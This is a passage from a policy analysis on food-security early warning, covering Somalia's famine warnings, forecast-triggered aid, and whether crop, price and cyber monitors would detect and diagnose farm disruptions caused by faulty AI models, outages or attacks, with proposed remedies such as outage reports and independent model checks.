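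The warnings before the current crisis also came early. FEWS NET's *Somalia Key Message Update September 2025* (2025) reported that donors had funded only 19.8 percent of that year's aid plan, and projected that food aid would reach just 9 percent of people in need by November. That November, FEWS NET (2025) warned that dry conditions would increase malnutrition and deaths.

In January 2026 the United States, once Somalia's largest donor, froze nearly all its humanitarian aid there, accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid and destroying a warehouse. In April, FEWS NET's *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026) warned of a credible risk of famine in part of the south. From April to June, aid reached only 12 percent of Somalis facing a food crisis or worse, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026).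 In June, FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) warned that more areas would be at risk if flooding was extreme. In late November, the UN still listed Somalia among the five places facing the gravest threats.

CSIS concludes that even perfect data may not overcome political priorities, a lack of money and obstacles to delivering aid. Donors also have reason to hesitate when projections tend to be pessimistic, because they may pay to respond to a crisis that never happens.

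But a warning does not have to be certain to justify acting early. Early aid is worthwhile when:

chance of a crisis × harm the aid would prevent > cost of the aid

If aid costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm, it is worth sending whenever the chance of a crisis is above 25 percent. A projection that is right less than half the time can easily meet that standard. But donors have less incentive to act early, because they pay for false alarms while the people who go hungry suffer most of the harm from waiting.

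Some aid agencies try to avoid the delay by agreeing in advance which forecasts will trigger funding. In June 2020 the UN released funds for Somalia because projections showed that the pandemic, locusts and floods would together increase hunger. Since 2024 the Red Cross has had a similar plan for droughts in Somalia, which requires both a drought forecast and a FEWS NET projection that reaches a set threshold. Agreeing in advance makes the decision less political, but the Red Cross money depends on FEWS NET staying in operation. If the Red Cross switched to IPC projections without changing the threshold, its plan would probably release money less often.

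## Would they catch a disruption caused by AI?

A large failure would be easy to notice because machines would stop, seedlings would die or prices would jump. Tracing the damage to an AI system would take longer. If an AI system gave bad planting advice, official crop estimates would probably come too late for farmers to replant.

The table covers whether the monitoring systems would catch each of the five scenarios. Entries in italics are inferences. The rest are based on past incidents, none of which is known to have involved a failed AI system.

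| Scenario | First visible sign | Who would see it | Likely delay | Would they identify the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared platform fails | Tractors lose steering *or stop* | Farmers and dealers, *then USDA's weekly planting count* | Same day on farms, *one to two weeks in national figures* | *Which service failed, yes; why it failed, perhaps not for weeks* |
| B: shared model gives wrong advice | *Thin or wilting seedlings* | *Farmers and agronomists, then crop monitors* | *Two to three weeks locally, two to four months nationally* | *Probably not* |
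| C: attack on farm or grain systems | Locked screens or altered settings | The victim, then regulators and the Food and Ag-ISAC | Hours for the victim, weeks for everyone else | The attack, yes; whether AI helped, often not |
| D: crop disease spread with AI's help | Diseased plants | Farmers, then laboratories | Weeks | The disease, yes; *a deliberate release, probably not* |
| E: false information about supply | A sudden price move | Traders, *then IFPRI's price alerts* | Minutes to see the move, half an hour to months to correct the claim | Traders often can; *price alerts cannot* |

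Scenario B rests almost entirely on inference because nothing like it has happened on a large scale. It is also the scenario in which a few weeks' delay matters most.

### A planting model goes wrong

Suppose many American maize farms use the same model to set planting depth, and its settings are too deep for heavy soils, so many seedlings never reach the surface. This timeline combines the usual Midwestern maize calendar with the monitors' publication dates.

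| Weeks after planting | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (late April) | Farmers plant at the depth the model sets |
| 2 to 3 (mid-May) | Seedlings come up thin, and farmers start to notice |
| 3 to 4 | USDA's weekly count shows fewer fields emerging than usual, and maize futures may rise |
| 5 (end of May) | Full crop insurance for newly planted maize ends in much of the Midwest |
| 5 to 6 (early June) | The Crop Monitor describes conditions at the end of May, when satellites still see mostly bare soil |
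| **7 (mid-June)** | **Replanting maize for grain stops being worthwhile in most places** |
| 9 to 10 (early July) | Satellite images show thin crops, and the next Crop Monitor can report them |
| 10 onwards | Governments start to respond, mainly to prices |
| 15 (mid-August) | USDA publishes its first yield forecast based on a survey of farmers |

Farmers would have about a month between the first thin rows and mid-June. That is enough time to replant, although late maize yields less and everyone would want seed at once. Farmers could spend much of that month working out what was wrong. A farmer with one poor field would probably blame cold soil or a bad batch of seed. An agronomist with 40 customers might spot a pattern sooner, especially if only some of them used the model.

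Futures prices would probably react before the satellites or the official forecasts, as they did in the 2012 drought. But traders who saw slow emergence in the weekly count would most likely blame a cold spring. They might expect the crop to catch up, which would keep the price from rising as much as it should.

USDA's August forecast would come about eight weeks too late for replanting. But farmers in Argentina and Brazil sow their maize from September onwards, so they could still plant more, and importers could look for other suppliers before the American harvest.

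Some errors would show up much later. If the model recommended too little nitrogen, leaves might not turn yellow until July, when some farmers could still add fertiliser but it would be too late to replant. If it recommended varieties that ripen too slowly, the first clear sign might be frost damage in autumn.

A wrong monsoon forecast in India would be easier to diagnose, since anyone with a rain gauge could see within days that the rain had not come. But the early crop statistics could mislead. India's agriculture ministry publishes the area sown each week, and farmers who sowed too early would raise that figure while their seedlings were dying.

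India's government might also restrict exports long before it knew the size of the loss from the official crop estimate, and before there was any finding about the software. It announced its 2023 rice ban in July, when farmers were still planting that year's main crop.

### Crop monitors see damage without its cause

A thin maize field looks much the same from above whether the cause is cold soil, poor seed or a wrong machine setting. National averages make the problem even harder to detect. If a fifth of farms use a faulty AI model and lose 10 percent of their yield, the national yield falls by 2 percent, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of slightly bad weather.

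Comparing farms that used the model with neighbours that did not would make the fault much clearer. In this example, users' yields would be 10 percent lower on similar soil in the same weather. The comparison requires a list of which fields used which software. Suppliers have that information for their own customers, but crop monitors do not.

Even when the damage is obvious, finding out who or what caused it can take weeks. French supermarkets knew on 12 October 2026 that their refrigerators were too warm, and one early suggestion was that an AI laboratory's experiment had gone wrong. French authorities later blamed Iran, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026), published almost six weeks after the attack.

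DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Confirms Cyberthreat on Loan Software Amid Widespread Systems Outages* (2026) is mainly about a breach at USDA itself. On 16 November, the part of the department that runs farm programmes told staff that a breach involved its mapping, payment and contracting systems, and that those systems were shut down. The article reports that the disruption delayed some loans, payments and conservation work, though USDA said no data had been lost.

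Other large organisations had technical trouble that month, and the White House attributed many of those outages to system upgrades. Three days after the notice, the responsible USDA official told reporters that his department's problem was a "cyberthreat" and not a software update. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that day that it was still unclear who was behind it. On the fifth day, the Iowa Farmers Union said it knew only what was public.

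If farmers had been trying to find out why their planters were malfunctioning, five days would have been much of the time they had to replant. USDA also had an advantage over those farmers because its own security staff were examining its own computers.

The known damage was to farm services, not crop estimates. But USDA's statisticians also use the acreage that farmers register at local offices, which for maize mostly happens by mid-July. A similar outage in July could weaken the official figures just when the government needed them to measure a loss.

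### Cyber agencies see incidents without the lost grain

Security bodies, by contrast, may learn that an attack has happened but not how many tonnes of grain are at risk. The Food and Ag-ISAC, for example, counts ransomware attacks by month and by criminal gang, and attributes 47 of those through July 2026 to a gang called Qilin. A wheat importer would instead want to know how much storage, milling or planting capacity had stopped.

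Company filings are little better for this purpose. US rules give a company four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material to investors, not after finding the intruder, which helps explain AGCO's 22-day delay. Wenk reported that AGCO called the incident "reasonably likely" to reduce its revenue and profit for the year and expected to recover much of the lost PTx revenue later. Investors need that information, but a grain analyst would have to know how many planters were waiting for parts and how much land they normally cover.

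The US government also has known gaps. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published on 19 November 2026, examined how USDA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protect the food sector from cyberattacks. A 2021 law gives the two agencies 16 requirements. They had met most of them, but five were unmet or only partly met, all in information sharing and emergency preparedness.

Two of the gaps would matter early in a crisis. USDA and the FDA do not give real-time threat information to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates national cyber defence. They also have not run an exercise for a cyberattack on the food sector since 2024, according to GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern*. Beach (2026) noted in *GAO reports cyber threat problems at FDA and USDA* that the FDA had also failed to meet a requirement to plan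 for food-related cyber emergencies.

Both agencies blamed a lack of staff and money. One industry group told the GAO that its main federal contact had left. Only six private organisations gave their views, so such complaints may not be typical, but the finding about exercises does not depend on them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, accepted the GAO's recommendations. USDA rejected the two addressed to it and asked the GAO to remove or redirect them, but the GAO kept them.

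Meeting all 16 requirements would help officials warn other companies about an attack, but would not by itself show how much food was missing.

### When monitors use the same AI

Early warning systems are starting to use AI too, some of it from the same sources as the farm tools. Google's NeuralGCM, a weather model that uses machine learning, contributed to India's 2025 monsoon forecasts. CSIS suggests that it could also help researchers forecast hunger by predicting rainfall further ahead. If its rainfall predictions were wrong, farmers could sow at the wrong time while the hunger forecast showed a normal season.

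Suppose a farm model is badly wrong in 5 percent of seasons, and an independent monitor misses 20 percent of those failures. A failure then goes unnoticed in 1 percent of seasons. If the monitor instead relies on the same weather model as the farm model and misses 80 percent of the failures, that figure rises to 4 percent, even though the farm model is no less accurate.

Shared data are most dangerous in forecasts, because rain gauges, satellites and field surveys later record what happened. If monitors rely on the same model, an error in it could therefore delay a warning by weeks without hiding a failed harvest altogether. The delay would be longer in countries with few rain gauges and surveys, which are often where AI estimates are most attractive.

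Systems that rely on news reports have a different weakness. In Scenario E, false stories about a shortage might raise the World Bank's news-based measures of hunger, and officials could mistake the increase for independent confirmation of the stories.

CSIS warns that AI can spread the effects of biased or incomplete data further and faster, and recommends that local experts check the results. These checks would be a useful safeguard if the experts got information from outside the model, for example by visiting fields or calling grain traders.

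### Would AI incident reports help?

Laws on AI incidents would probably not cover bad farm advice. The European Union's AI Act sets out a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps run road traffic, digital networks and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not AI that advises farmers on growing crops. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. If a chatbot based on one of these models ruined crops across a region, the loss might count as serious harm to property.

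California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is narrower. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, and its definition of a catastrophic risk requires at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm must also come from help with certain weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits largely on its own, or from a model that escapes human control. Crop losses caused by a model recommending the wrong planting depth would meet none of these last conditions, even if a large amount of maize was lost.

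Public databases have no such thresholds. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor can include almost any harm linked to AI, but both rely heavily on news reports. A farm failure would normally appear in them only after a journalist connected it to AI. They could help researchers study the failure later but would be unlikely to reveal it during the planting season.

### Are prices and satellites enough?

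There is a good argument against building separate systems for AI-caused disruptions. A country short of wheat needs to know how much is missing, how long it must wait for more and who will sell to it. Losing a tonne of wheat has the same effect on bread prices whether drought or software caused the loss. Satellites observe crops without relying on the farms' computers, and traders have a strong financial reason to find shortages early. Governments would also respond in the same way whatever the cause, mainly by releasing stocks and keeping trade open.

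The 2012 drought supports the point about traders. AI failures large enough to affect world supplies may also be so rare that money for a dedicated monitor would do more good if spent on ordinary crop surveys, which help with every kind of shortage.

The argument works best once a crop is visibly damaged. Before that, prices can react only to what traders know, and satellites can detect little of a maize crop that has barely emerged. The cause also affects whether other countries are at risk. If a bad update ruined American planting in May, Brazilian farmers would need to know before using the same software in September, whereas they would need no such warning about a drought in Iowa.

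Knowing the cause could also keep exporters with healthy crops from restricting sales as a precaution, if engineers can show that those exporters' farms do not use the faulty system. Prices are a particularly poor guide in Scenario E, because the false report moved them. They are also a poorer guide to rice than to wheat or maize.

Prices, satellites and surveys are mostly enough to estimate a shortage and plan food aid. Further monitoring would have to be justified by its use in the first few weeks after a fault and in preventing the same fault in the next planting season.

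### What would shorten the delay?

Four remedies could help with those two tasks. The costs and time savings in this table are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Cost | Delay it could remove | Scenarios it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage reports that include the acreage affected | Low | Two to three weeks | A and C |
| A link between cyber and crop monitors | Low | Weeks or months of searching for the cause | A, B and C |
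| Independent checks on shared models | Moderate, every year | All of it, if the check finds the error before planting | B |
| Joint exercises | Low to moderate | Days of confusion after an alert | All five |

**Outage reports** would use information that many suppliers already have, because their equipment records where it is used. If a supplier reported that its service had failed on a fifth of US maize acreage, and agronomists expected an average yield loss of 5 percent there, the expected national loss would be about 1 percent of the crop, or 4 million tonnes. This estimate would be crude, but it would be available within days.

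Companies would have reasons to resist, since the reports could embarrass them and would move futures prices. Anyone who saw a report early could profit by trading on it. Regulators could limit early trading by publishing the reports at a fixed time, as USDA does with its crop reports. Regulators would also need to give traders an easy way to confirm that a report was real, because a forged one could cause the panic in Scenario E.

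A few analysts who know whom to call could begin to link the monitoring of outages with the monitoring of crops. If the Food and Ag-ISAC learned of a long outage, the analysts could ask crop monitors to check the affected area closely. If satellite images showed unexplained damage, they could ask suppliers whether the damaged fields were managed with the same software. Farmers may not want to share their field records with the government, but a supplier could compare the records itself and release only the result.

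Independent checks would improve protection against bad advice the most. Before each season, testers could run a model on past years that its developers had not used for training, much as Masiwal and colleagues did for monsoon forecasts. They would need to repeat the test after every major update, which accounts for much of the cost. A model that passed could still fail in unusual weather.

Farmers could add a cheap check by planting one strip of each field without the model's advice. If that strip came up better than the rest, they would know by about the third week that something was wrong and that the model was the likely cause. Agronomists already use such strips to compare seeds and fertilisers. Strips would work less well for checking advice on sowing dates, because a farmer might have to bring the machinery back just to sow the strip.

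**Joint exercises** could show officials which phone numbers no longer work and who has the authority to speak to the markets, though they would not help detect a disruption sooner. The exercises that the GAO found missing would mainly prepare agencies and companies for an attack. For a threat to grain supplies, they should also include crop forecasters and the officials who decide on export restrictions.

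Daigle and Odd propose similar exercises for Canada to test how essential parts of the food system would keep running without their digital services. They also want a national centre for farm cybersecurity, minimum expectations for technology suppliers, and a map of shared digital services. The map should come first, because an outage report or a model check is much more useful when officials know how many farms depend on the system.
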